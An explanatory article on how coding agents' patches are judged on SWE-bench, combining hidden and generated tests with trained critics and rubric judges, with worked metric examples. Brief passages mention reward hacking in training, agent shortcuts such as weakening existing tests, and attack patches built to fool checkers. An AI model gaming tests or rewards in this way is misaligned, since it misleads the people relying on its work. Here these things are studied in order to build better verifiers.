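# Judging coding agents' work by combining test results with learned critics

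## What do tests and critics each tell us about a patch?

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a software repository, reading and editing files and running commands over many steps. At the end it submits a patch, a change to the code that should fix a bug or add a feature. Two common ways to judge a patch automatically are tests and critics. Tests are short programs that call the changed code and compare what it does with what it should do. They show how the code behaved, but only on the inputs somebody chose. A critic is a model that reads the patch, and often the record of the agent's work, without running anything. It can consider the whole change, but it only estimates whether the patch is right. Since 2025, researchers have combined the two to pick the best of an agent's attempts and to train agents.

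Most of this work uses the task design from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A model receives the issue's text and a copy of the project as it was before anyone fixed the issue, and has to write the fix.

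### From issue to patch

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints a short issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-specified task. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into an algebraic expression. When a user gave it the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, the program crashed with an error because the variable `kern` had no value at the point where the code used it. The issue contains only the input, the line that failed and the error message. From these, a programmer can already guess that for some inputs the program reaches that line without having set `kern`.

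A coding agent would begin from the same few lines of text and work in a loop. At each step, the model writes a thought (a sentence or two of reasoning) and a command, the computer runs the command, and the output goes back to the model. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows one such step on another SymPy file, 3,093 lines long. The model writes that the code needs to check that all the powers are the same. Its command replaces lines 404 to 407, and the file viewer then prints the edited passage so the model can see the result.

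For the `kernS` issue, a reasonable approach is to search for the function, open the file, write a small script that reproduces the crash, give `kern` a value on every code path, run the script again and submit. Real attempts often follow similar steps. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows a short successful one in which the agent looks around the repository, reads more closely, writes a script to reproduce the bug, runs it, edits the code and checks the fix.

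The attempt produces a patch and a trajectory. The patch is a small text file that lists the lines to remove and add at each place in the code. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including the agent's thoughts, its commands and their outputs. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, write it as an alternating sequence of observations and actions, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂ and so on, where the observations include the issue, command outputs and error messages. The successful trajectories they collected to train their agent averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By contrast, the median human fix in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines. A critic that reads the trajectory therefore has far more material than one that reads only the patch. Some of that material is evidence, such as the output of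 a script that no longer crashes, and some is the agent's own account of how well the work went.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The grade comes from tests that human programmers wrote. When somebody fixes an issue on GitHub, they usually submit the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez and colleagues went through about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran each pull request's tests without the fix and then with it, and sorted the tests by their results.

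Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that a patch hasn't broken working behavior. The benchmark includes only problems with at least one fail-to-pass test. For the `kernS` issue, the test that came with the fix asserts that the function returns 2x/(x−1) when given the user's text. The old code crashes on that line, and any repair that returns the right expression passes, however it is implemented.

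To grade an agent's patch, a script restores the project to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the human-written tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply, the script tries to repair its formatting, and if that fails, the patch scores zero. Otherwise, every test on the two lists must pass for the patch to get any credit, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) applies the same rule: a patch that fixes half of the bug, a patch that fixes the bug but breaks another feature, and an attempt that produces no valid patch all count as unsuccessful.

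The median problem has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so usually a single test checks whether the patch solves the issue, while the others check that it doesn't break the rest of the code. An incorrect patch can therefore pass, and a correct one can fail. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that on average 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the human fix under further tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of 138 problems that a strong model often failed. Those problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software developers had screened for fairness in 2024. Much of the research on critics reports results on this subset and counts a patch as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, so a critic that agrees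 perfectly with the tests also repeats their mistakes.

### Hidden tests and generated tests

An agent may run any tests the project already contains, but it never sees the fail-to-pass tests, because those were added with the human fix. Researchers call the tests that decide the grade hidden tests. If a task comes with hidden tests and a working installation of the software, a researcher can let an agent try it many times and automatically check which attempts succeeded. The researcher can then use the results to label examples for training a critic and as rewards for training the agent.

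Tasks of this sort take a lot of labor and computing time to build. Pan and colleagues made SWE-Gym, which has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, and spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time getting old versions of the software to run. Jain and colleagues built more than 8,100 tasks from ordinary changes in a project's history, whether or not anyone had filed an issue. Where a change had no tests of its own, they had a model write some after showing it the correct fix.

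Outside training and grading, there are no hidden tests. When a user reports a new bug, nobody has yet written the test that confirms the fix. Experiments on choosing among attempts imitate this situation. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, let their models inspect the code and its existing tests, but withhold the hidden tests, the human fix and the project's later history. To test the new behaviour, a system must then write its own tests, called generated tests. Jain and colleagues trained a separate agent to do this. It explores the repository, looks at how existing tests work, and writes a script of ten tests for the issue. A patch scores one point for each of these tests it passes, but scores zero if any rival patch does better on the project's existing tests.

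The expected result in a hidden fail-to-pass test has been checked against a fix that the maintainers accepted. A generated test has no accepted fix to check against, so a model has to work out from the issue what the code should do. In the `kernS` case this is easy for the user's own input. It is harder when the testing agent tries other inputs, such as a nested fraction or a badly formed string, because the issue gives no guidance on whether the function should return something or raise an error. A generated test can be wrong in the same way as a patch, since both come from a model's reading of the issue.

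### Critics and hybrid verifiers

A critic, also called an execution-free verifier or a reward model, scores a whole patch or trajectory without checking it against expected results. Some critics are trained for this task. Pan and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a language model on trajectories that tests had labelled successful or unsuccessful. Given a new issue, trajectory and patch, the model estimates the probability that the agent solved the problem.

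Other critics are prompted judges, which are general models asked for a verdict. Raghavendra and colleagues tried a judge that reads the issue and the patch and predicts whether the patch is correct. In a second method, an agent first explores the repository and writes a rubric for the issue, a checklist with each item weighted from 1 to 3. A judge then marks each item as met or unmet, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. Their judges never see the trajectory, because earlier work had found that an agent's written thoughts could unduly sway a critic.

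Much of the interest in critics is practical. Running tests requires a working installation of the software for every attempt, while a critic needs only text. Tests can also leave patches tied, as when eight patches all pass every generated test. A critic gives graded scores, which seldom tie. However, a critic that reads only the patch has no information about what the code does when it runs. A critic that reads the trajectory has some, but only from the commands the agent ran.

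A hybrid verifier uses both signals. The simplest version adds the critic's score, which is at most 1, to the number of generated tests that the patch passes. Patches that pass more tests then rank higher, and the critic's score orders patches that pass the same number. Jain and colleagues built their hybrid around this sum.

### Choosing an attempt and training an agent

Systems use verifiers of any kind in two ways. The simpler is to choose among several patches. Because an agent's output varies from run to run, a system can have it try the same issue *k* times, score the *k* patches and submit the one with the highest score. This leaves the agent unchanged but takes *k* times the computing, plus the computing needed for the verifier.

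The other use is as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Over many tasks the model learns to do whatever earns reward, including things the designers did not intend to encourage.

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*. They recommend using test results as the main reward for resolving issues wherever a repository's tests are available, with critics only as auxiliary signals. They argue that tests are the most faithful measure of whether a patch works, and that test results don't depend on any model, whereas learned scores may drift as models change. They add that people look for substitutes because running a whole repository's tests at every training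 step takes a lot of compute.

When a verifier chooses the wrong attempt, one issue goes unsolved, and later choices are unaffected. But when it rewards a wrong patch during training, the model becomes more likely to write similar patches.

### Measuring a verifier on ten attempts

Papers on verifiers report half a dozen measures, and a small invented example shows how they relate. Suppose an agent attempts each of five issues, A to E, twice. A patch counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests. Each patch also gets a score from a critic and a pass or fail from a set of generated tests.

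| Attempt | Hidden tests | Critic's score | Generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | pass | 0.95 | pass |
| A2 | fail | 0.30 | fail |
| B1 | pass | 0.40 | pass |
| B2 | fail | 0.85 | fail |
| C1 | pass | 0.80 | pass |
| C2 | pass | 0.60 | fail |
| D1 | fail | 0.70 | pass |
| D2 | fail | 0.20 | fail |
| E1 | pass | 0.90 | pass |
| E2 | fail | 0.10 | pass |

Pass@k is the share of issues with at least one correct attempt among *k*. Here *k* is 2 and four of the five issues have a correct attempt, so Pass@2 is 80%. No verifier can score higher than that by choosing among these attempts. Best@k is the share of issues where the verifier chooses a correct attempt. The critic chooses A1, B2, C1, D1 and E1, of which three are correct, so Best@2 is 60%. Picking at random would give 50% on average. Real verifiers also score between random and perfect choice. For Qwen3-32B with 16 attempts per issue,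 Raghavendra and colleagues report 22.6% for random choice, 40.6% for their rubrics and 51.4% for perfect choice.

For some purposes a verifier has to accept or reject each patch. If the critic accepts every patch that scores above 0.5, it accepts two of the five wrong patches (B2 and D1) and rejects one of the five right ones (B1). Its false acceptance rate is therefore 40% and its false rejection rate 20%. A stricter threshold would trade false acceptances for false rejections.

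AUC (area under the curve) summarises the critic without a threshold. It is the probability that the critic scores a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The critic orders 20 of the table's 25 such pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.80. Raghavendra and colleagues report 0.886 for their rubric scores, measured against the hidden tests. A high AUC does not guarantee good choices, because most of the pairs compare attempts at different issues, and a critic can do well on those by telling easy issues from hard ones. Only issues A, B and E have both a correct and an incorrect attempt, and the critic chooses correctly on two of them.

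Calibration error is the average gap between a critic's stated confidence and how often it is right. It is usually computed by grouping attempts with similar scores and averaging the groups' gaps, weighted by group size. In the table, the six scores above 0.5 average 0.80, but only four of the six patches are correct, a gap of 0.13. The four lower scores average 0.25, and one patch in four is correct, so there is no gap. The calibration error is therefore 0.08. Halving every score would keep the order the same, so AUC and Best@2 would not change and the critic would be just as good at choosing between patches. But the calibration error would rise to 0.21, and a system that still accepted only scores above 0.5 would reject all ten patches, making the critic useless for deciding whether a patch is fit to merge.

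The last column lets us combine the critic with the generated tests, which wrongly accept D1 and E2 and wrongly reject C2. Adding one point to the critic's score when a patch passes the tests ranks B1 above B2 and raises Best@2 from 60% to 80%, the maximum possible here. If the system instead accepts a patch only when both the critic and the tests accept it, false acceptances fall from the critic's two to one, because D1 is the only bad patch that passes both checks. False rejections rise from one to two, because B1 and C2 each fail one check. The total is three errors, the same as for the critic or the tests alone.

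Because these numbers are invented, they can't establish which result is typical. They do show that combining the signals can help us choose between patches without changing the total number of wrong verdicts, and that a patch like D1, on which both signals err, is misjudged either way. Real tests and critics also make mistakes, though not necessarily on the same patches, so the question is whether using both produces fewer errors than using one or only shifts the errors to different patches.

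## How is a critic trained to score work it does not run?

A critic can catch the tests' mistakes only if it has not learned to repeat them, so the source of its training labels matters. These labels usually come from hidden tests. Researchers run the tests on an agent's many attempts, then fine-tune a language model to tell the successes from the failures without running the code.

### A one-word verdict

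Pan and colleagues released a critic of this kind in December 2024, together with the SWE-Gym tasks. They trained it on trajectories they had already collected to train agents. The successful ones were 443 from the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 875 from their own agent, a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. All of these agents worked in OpenHands, an open-source program that gives a model a terminal and a file editor. The researchers added an equal number of failures, drawn at random from the same two groups, for a total of 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures. They left out any trajectory longer than 32,000 tokens.

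Each training example is one long text that opens with instructions to act as an expert judge and check whether the assistant finished the main task, handled the edge cases, left errors in the solution and verified that it works. The whole trajectory follows, and then the question of whether the assistant resolved the user's request. The right answer is YES if the patch passed the hidden tests and NO if it failed them.

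Fine-tuning adjusts the model to give the right answer a higher probability. The penalty for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a trajectory that succeeded, the penalty is 0.11 if the model gave YES a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave YES a probability of 0.1. If the model cannot tell the trajectories in a group apart and 70% of them succeeded, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives YES a probability of 0.7, so one-word answers are enough to teach it a graded score.

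To score a new trajectory, the researchers don't ask the critic for its answer. They read off the probabilities it assigns to the two words at the point where the answer would come, and compute

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6, NO 0.2 and all other words together 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the combined probability of YES and NO excludes the probability given to other words. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

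Pan and colleagues tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified with their own 32-billion-parameter agent. The agent solved 20.6% of the tasks on its first attempt, 29.8% when the critic chose among eight attempts, and 32.0% when the critic chose among sixteen. On average, each doubling of the number of attempts added a little under three percentage points.

Pass@16 was 42.8%, which is 10.8 points above Best@16, so for 54 of the 500 tasks at least one of the sixteen patches was correct but the critic preferred a wrong one. For 57.2% of the tasks the agent never produced a correct patch, and no verifier could have helped. The gap between Pass@k and Best@k is the share of tasks that failed because of the critic's choice, and it grew from 8.0 points at eight attempts to 10.8 at sixteen. Each further attempt may add a correct patch, but it may also add a wrong one that the critic overrates.

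The critic that reached 29.8% was fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added weights. A critic trained by adjusting all of its weights reached only 27.2%. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA reduced overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. That is plausible, since the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on only 2,636 examples. However, the LoRA critic trained for at most two passes over the data and the other for up to five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

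The team built a second set of critics for MoatlessTools, an agent program that leads a model through fixed stages. These critics read the issue, the relevant code and the patch instead of a full trajectory. The researchers kept at most two successes per issue so that easy issues would not dominate the training data. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, the critic with 32 billion parameters raised its agent's success rate from 19.7% to 26.3% by choosing among eight attempts. Its results were still improving at eight attempts, while those of a critic with 7 billion parameters stopped improving after four.

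### More examples and longer records

A year later, *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) kept the one-word verdict and the same formula but scaled up almost everything else. The researchers collected over 400,000 trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Flash and the larger Max. The tasks came from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench and SWE-smith. After removing incomplete attempts, attempts with faulty commands and surplus failures, they had about 100,000 trajectories from roughly 170 projects. They labeled each one using its task's fail-to-pass tests. The critic started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token, and it read the final patch as well as the trajectory.

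Before settling on this recipe, the team varied one ingredient at a time. Critics trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of attempts grew. More attempts can only raise Pass@k, but they also make it more likely that a wrong patch gets an inflated score and is chosen. If a critic wildly overrates one wrong patch in fifty, the chance of at least one such patch is 8% among four wrong attempts and 48% among thirty-two. Shum and colleagues give much the same explanation, that a poorly trained critic scores more unfamiliar trajectories as attempts accumulate and may overrate one of them. The threshold is not universal, since the SWE-Gym critic had 2,636 training examples and still improved up to sixteen attempts, though it was choosing among attempts by the agent that had supplied most of its successful examples.

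Critics trained on more than 20,000 examples generally selected better when they had more attempts to choose from, but training on more than about 25,000 examples improved selection little. Calibration error, by contrast, fell from 0.481 with 500 training examples to about a seventh of that with 100,000. A team that only wants to pick the best of several patches can therefore stop collecting data much earlier than one that needs to know how far to trust a score.

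The mix of successes and failures in the training data also mattered more for calibration than for selection. With two successes to each failure, the critic picked a correct patch for 62.0% of Flash's tasks and had a calibration error of 0.080. With one success to eight failures, it still picked correctly for 60.2%, but the error rose to 0.349. This is partly because the penalty described above pulls scores towards the success rate in the training data. If half of some group of trajectories really succeed, but the training set holds eight failures for every success, the best score for that group in training is 1 in 9. The scores then no longer match real success rates, but their order barely changes. This can't be the whole explanation. Flash solves about half its tasks, so an even mix should have suited it best, but the 2:1 mix did better on every measure.

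A critic can read only a limited amount of text at once, and by late 2025 agents worked for much longer than they had a year before. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the same as the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym critics had, the critic could score only 12.5% of the test trajectories. The rest got no score, so a long correct attempt could never be chosen. The critic could score 88.3% of trajectories at 64,000 tokens and all of them at 256,000. The share of tasks for which the chosen patch was correct rose from 67.4% at 32,000 tokens to 74.4% at 256,000. The longer limit roughly doubles the memory a critic needs.

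Under the final recipe, choosing among 32 attempts raised Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6% to 62.0%, and Max's from 67.0% to 74.6%. Shum and colleagues ran older critics on the same attempts. Choosing with the SWE-Gym critic gave 51.2% for Flash and 65.4% for Max, slightly worse than submitting a single attempt. The critic from DeepSWE, a 2025 project that trained on R2E-Gym tasks, read up to 76,000 tokens and gave 53.2% and 66.2%.

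AUC barely reflects this difference. On Flash's attempts, the SWE-Gym critic scored 0.776 and SWE-RM scored 0.783, yet the results of their selections differed by more than ten points. Much of a critic's AUC can come from telling easy issues from hard ones. Because of this, and because critics with equal selection gains behaved very differently as training rewards, Shum and colleagues recommend reporting selection, AUC and calibration together.

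### Judging by checklist

Training these critics takes tens of thousands of test runs before they can save any. A capable general model can also judge patches without this training. The most fully tested example is a January 2026 method by Raghavendra and colleagues, in which an agent writes a rubric for each issue and a judge scores the patch against it.

The rubric agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, gets up to 30 turns to explore the repository with search and file-viewing tools. It must then submit a file of criteria under four headings: file change (whether the edits are small and in the right place), spec alignment (whether the patch does what the issue requests), integrity (whether the patch avoids shortcuts such as weakening existing tests), and runtime (how the changed code would behave when it runs). Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than twenty criteria per issue on average.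 GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, then scored the patches against the rubric. If the agent failed to produce a readable rubric, every patch for that issue scored zero.

One of their examples concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. A user had placed a small chart inside a larger one and saved the figure with its margins trimmed, and the program crashed because a function received nothing where it needed a drawing object. A patch by Qwen3-32B made the function return a box of zero size whenever the drawing object was missing. This stopped the crash, and the patch passed the hidden tests. But the layout code now ignored the small chart, so the saved figure no longer showed it in the right place. The rubric required a fix that preserved the small chart's position and size, and the patch scored low.

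The same rubric also shows the weakness of the approach. One item required the patch to set a particular variable before a particular call, so a patch that fixed the bug correctly in another way would have lost that point.

To compare verifiers, Raghavendra and colleagues had two models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified sixteen times, then used each method to choose one patch per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

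| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other fifteen | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Most generated tests passed | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Most similar to a stronger agent's own fix | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Highest score from a judge that reads issue and patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Highest rubric score | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

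For Qwen3-32B, rubrics closed 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice, compared with 50% for the plain judge and 38% for generated tests. Rubrics beat the plain judge by 3.5 points for one model and 4.0 for the other. With 500 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about ±2.2 points, so the lead is not large compared with that error. However, all the methods chose from the same attempts, and the lead held for both models.

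Exploring the repository accounts for some of the lead. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote its rubrics from the issue alone, the score fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, which eliminated the advantage over the plain judge, and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. The scores fell because the criteria were less specific. Without access to the code, the model wrote that a patch should modify the file that generates HTML for a certain feature. With access, it named the class and the file, which a judge can check against a patch with little room for interpretation.

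The choice of rubric writer mattered more than the choice of judge, apparently because most of the difficult thinking goes into deciding what to check. Rubrics from the strongest commercial models led to a correct choice on about 54% of the Qwen3-Coder tasks, against roughly 45% for good open coding models and 43% for Qwen3-32B. Raising the judge, GPT-5, from low to high reasoning added less than a point. When the judge marked the same 100 items five times each, its marks varied on 2% of the items written by Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B.

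One reason to have the stronger model write a rubric rather than fix the bug itself is cost. Writing a rubric with Sonnet 4.5 cost about 25 cents per issue, while having it write its own fix cost about 64 cents. Marking sixteen patches against the rubric brought the total to 29 cents. By the same accounting, generating tests cost 52 cents per issue.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried to teach a small model to write rubrics, by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 2,000 examples of Sonnet 4.5 doing so. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model as an ordinary SWE-Gym-style critic on 4,696 patches with test labels. Using its rubrics led to much better choices of patch than using the critic. However, in their standard set-up GPT-5 marks the patches against the rubrics, whereas the critic had to reach its verdict unaided. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to write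 useful criteria, but weaker evidence that rubrics are a better training target than verdicts.

### Critics that investigate or explain before the verdict

Trained critics published since then have also moved towards doing some work before giving a score. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to investigate the repository first. The model drafts two to four questions about the fix, such as where in the code the change should take effect and what else it might break. Copies of the model search the files for answers in parallel, without running the software, and the critic then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The score comes from the probabilities of those two tokens, as in SWE-Gym.

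A stronger model produced the training examples by working through the same steps on patches with known test results, drawn from 3,700 issues. Zeng and colleagues kept only the examples where its verdict matched the tests. They argue that this teaches the critic to reason its way to a verdict. The filter removes investigations that reached the wrong verdict, but with only two possible verdicts, a model can easily be right by luck, so the remaining examples may still contain unsound reasoning.

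On a balanced set of attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.810, while the trained critics from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and DeepSWE scored between 0.610 and 0.667. Four general models not trained as critics scored higher than those three, from 0.694 (DeepSeek-V3.2) to 0.759 (GPT-5.4). On a second set, from Multi-SWE-bench, the best of the older trained critics scored about the same as the general models, and Dockerless scored highest, at 0.721. Training on test results did not by itself make a critic better than a strong general model, at least for the small and early critics in this comparison.

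Dockerless has an advantage over critics of the SWE-Gym type because it reads a reference patch, the known correct fix. Training tasks include this patch, so the critic can replace hidden tests when a team filters trajectories or trains an agent. A newly reported bug has no reference patch, so the method would need a substitute.

In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter critic to write an explanation before its verdict. They used a public collection of 258,000 trajectories, all produced by one agent model in OpenHands. For each of 5,195 issues, they gave GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed attempt and asked it to work out what made the difference. They rewrote these comparisons as judgements of single trajectories and fine-tuned the critic on them. They then trained the critic with reinforcement learning on the remaining training trajectories, which had test results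 but no explanations. The reward was +1 when the critic's verdict agreed with the tests and −1 when it didn't.

On 43,445 trajectories from issues that the critic had not seen, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. Two thirds of these trajectories were successes, so a program that always answered YES would also score 66%. The original model came close to doing this, identifying only 51 of the 14,704 failures. Fine-tuning taught it to answer NO, but it then rejected a third of the successes as well. Reinforcement learning recovered most of those. The final critic accepts 85% of the successes, but also 36% of the failures.

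Accuracy also varied by task source, with 82% on SWE-smith but 62% on R2E-Gym, where answering YES every time would have scored 68%. Hu and Chong suggest that the training data included too few R2E-Gym tasks. They have not yet checked whether the written explanations are sound. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it does not directly encourage sound explanations.

### Correct according to whom?

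Nearly all the trained critics above learn what counts as correct from hidden tests. The matplotlib patch passed its tests, so a training set would label it YES, and a critic would learn from it that a fix may make part of a figure vanish. Dockerless adds an investigation step and SWE-Critix adds explanations, but both still use tests to decide which verdicts count as right. A rubric does not depend on test labels, but the experiments still score it against tests. If a rubric leads to a patch other than the matplotlib one being chosen, the score does not improve, and the task counts as failed if no other patch passes.

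Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain errors. They removed tasks that no attempt had solved, since tests that every attempt fails are often too strict or check for something the issue never mentioned. They expect a large and varied training set to let the critic learn a cleaner notion of correctness than the individual tests provide. This is reasonable for scattered errors. If tests wrongly reject a few of a group of similar trajectories, the critic scores the group slightly lower, but the order of the scores stays the same. However, when the tests for some kind of change regularly miss the same fault, the examples with that fault are labeled YES, and more data of the same sort only reinforces the critic's tendency to accept it. Removing unsolved tasks doesn't filter out these cases, because lenient tests are easy to pass.

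A critic can learn from what people do with the code instead. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split about 38,000 conversations between OpenHands and its users into some 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent said it was finished. Their main measure of success was code survival, the fraction of the lines written in a segment that remained in the final merged version. They could compute it for only 4% of the segments.

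So that segments without a success label could also be used for training, a language model marked every segment for 24 features of behaviour, including misunderstanding the request, skipping tests and a frustrated reply from the user. This model was not shown whether the code had survived. The critic was then trained to predict the features for every segment, and success where a label existed. On benchmark tasks, where tests measured success, incomplete work, insufficient testing, insufficient debugging and insufficient analysis were each associated with a success rate 15 to 21 points lower. With real users, these links were weaker and less consistent.

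Critics that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark trajectories predicted real outcomes no better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.45 and 0.48. The reverse also held when Zeng and colleagues measured the OpenHands critic against hidden tests, where its AUC was 0.486 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.522 on Multi-SWE-bench. Yet Wang and colleagues report that their critic helped choose among eight attempts at the same SWE-bench task. It beat random choice by 15.9 points on the tasks where the choice could change the result. These findings are compatible because a critic may rank attempts at one issue well even if its scores are not reliably comparable between issues.

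Both kinds of label are imperfect measures of quality. Code may survive in a project because nobody noticed its bug, and a user may rewrite good code as a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler label, whether the project merged the pull request that contained the agent's work. Nearly twice as many segments had this label, but critics trained on it were worse at telling good work from bad. Several conversations can feed one pull request, and users often repair the agent's code before merging it, so the agent may get credit for work that the user did.

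## What do generated tests miss, and what do critics rely on?

In April 2025, Jain and colleagues used generated tests and a trained critic separately to choose from the same attempts, so the mistakes of the two methods can be compared directly. Their 32-billion-parameter agent tried every task in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. It solved 34.4% of the tasks with a single attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of all tasks. Generated tests picked a correct patch for 43.7% of the tasks and the critic for 42.8%. Both success rates levelled off long before the 26th attempt, and each method closed less than a third of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice.

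The testing agent was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-Coder. It learned from 2,203 recorded sessions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tests. The researchers hardly filtered these sessions, and they included failed ones. The critic was a 14-billion-parameter model that followed the SWE-Gym recipe, with 5,700 trajectories, half of them successes and half failures. The two methods scored almost the same but failed for different reasons.

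### Tests that cannot tell patches apart

A patch's test score is the number of generated tests it passes, so a test helps choose between two patches only if they get different results on it. The `kernS` issue, in which SymPy crashes on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, can illustrate how often two patches get the same result. Suppose the right patch gives the missing variable a value, and the wrong one catches every error and returns 0. The table shows the results of five invented tests on the old code and both patches.

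| Invented test | Old code | Right patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value: the user's text gives 2x/(x−1) | fail | pass | fail |
| No crash: the user's text gives any result | fail | pass | pass |
| Easy input: `2*x` gives 2x | pass | pass | pass |
| Bad import: the test loads `kernS` from the wrong file | fail | fail | fail |
| Missing bracket: `(2*x` gives a result, not an error | fail | fail | pass |

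Only the correct-value test passes the right patch and fails the wrong one. The no-crash test reproduces the bug, but both patches pass it. The easy-input test doesn't reproduce the bug, since the old code also passes it. The bad-import test stops with an error before it calls the function, so even a correct patch fails. The missing-bracket test is toxic because the right patch fails it by properly reporting the malformed text, while the wrong patch passes by hiding the error. The patches tie, with each passing three of the five tests. Without the correct-value test, the wrong patch would win by three to two.

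Jain and colleagues define these properties over all the patches for an issue, which they divide into right and wrong ones. Write pass(*p*, *t*) = 1 if patch *p* passes test *t*, and 0 if it fails. A test is distinguishing if

max over wrong patches of pass(*p*, *t*) ≠ max over right patches of pass(*p*, *t*),

and toxic if the left side is greater than the right. The maximum is 1 as soon as one patch in the group passes, so a toxic test is one that at least one wrong patch passes and every right patch fails. An issue's distinguishability rate is the share of its tests that are distinguishing. Toxic tests count towards it, because the two sides differ for them as well. In the example the rate is 40%, although only one of the two distinguishing tests points the right way.

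On most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests were distinguishing, so a script of ten tests would have at most one. This held for tests from the paper's own agent, tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote when prompted, and the published tests of Agentless, a 2024 system that repairs code in a fixed series of steps. Many of the other tests either passed on the unfixed code or failed on the correct fix, mostly because the test had a bug or stopped with an error. Most issues had no toxic tests, but on a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests. In a script of ten, that is one toxic test, and it decides which patch is chosen if the other nine leave the best patches tied.

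A test counts as undistinguishing if even one wrong patch out of twenty passes it along with the right patch, although it would still help to rule out the other nineteen. The rate of distinguishing tests therefore understates how well tests narrow the choice of patches. But it helps to explain why choosing by tests stops improving as attempts accumulate. Each further attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass the same tests as the right one, just as it is another chance for a critic to overrate a wrong patch.

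Jain and colleagues print parts of two real test scripts. One, for a SymPy issue about turning text such as `1 < 2` into an unevaluated inequality, separates right patches from wrong ones. The other is for a fix to Django, a Python web framework, that made a form's error message include the invalid choice the user had submitted. Most of that script's tests stop with errors before they reach any useful check. Its first test submits a choice that does not exist and reports the issue as resolved if the form raises no error, so a patch that made the form accept invalid choices would pass.

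### Executable checks by newer agents

These weaknesses could reflect the models of 2024. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including recent ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on a similar job. Working as an agent, each model received a task's description and software environment, but not its solution, and had to write a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution. The researchers then ran each program on solutions the agent had not seen.

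The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 such solutions. Forty-seven of the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, with 190 valid patches and 444 invalid ones. The rest check calls to software tools or changes in simulated applications. The valid patches include the original fix and alternative versions of it. The invalid ones include partial fixes, patches that break other features, and attacks designed to fool the checking program.

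Every model's programs rejected invalid solutions more reliably than they accepted valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best in the common set-up, accepting 67.4% and rejecting 94.6%. The programs did worse on code, where they accepted only 40.2% of valid patches, averaged over all models.

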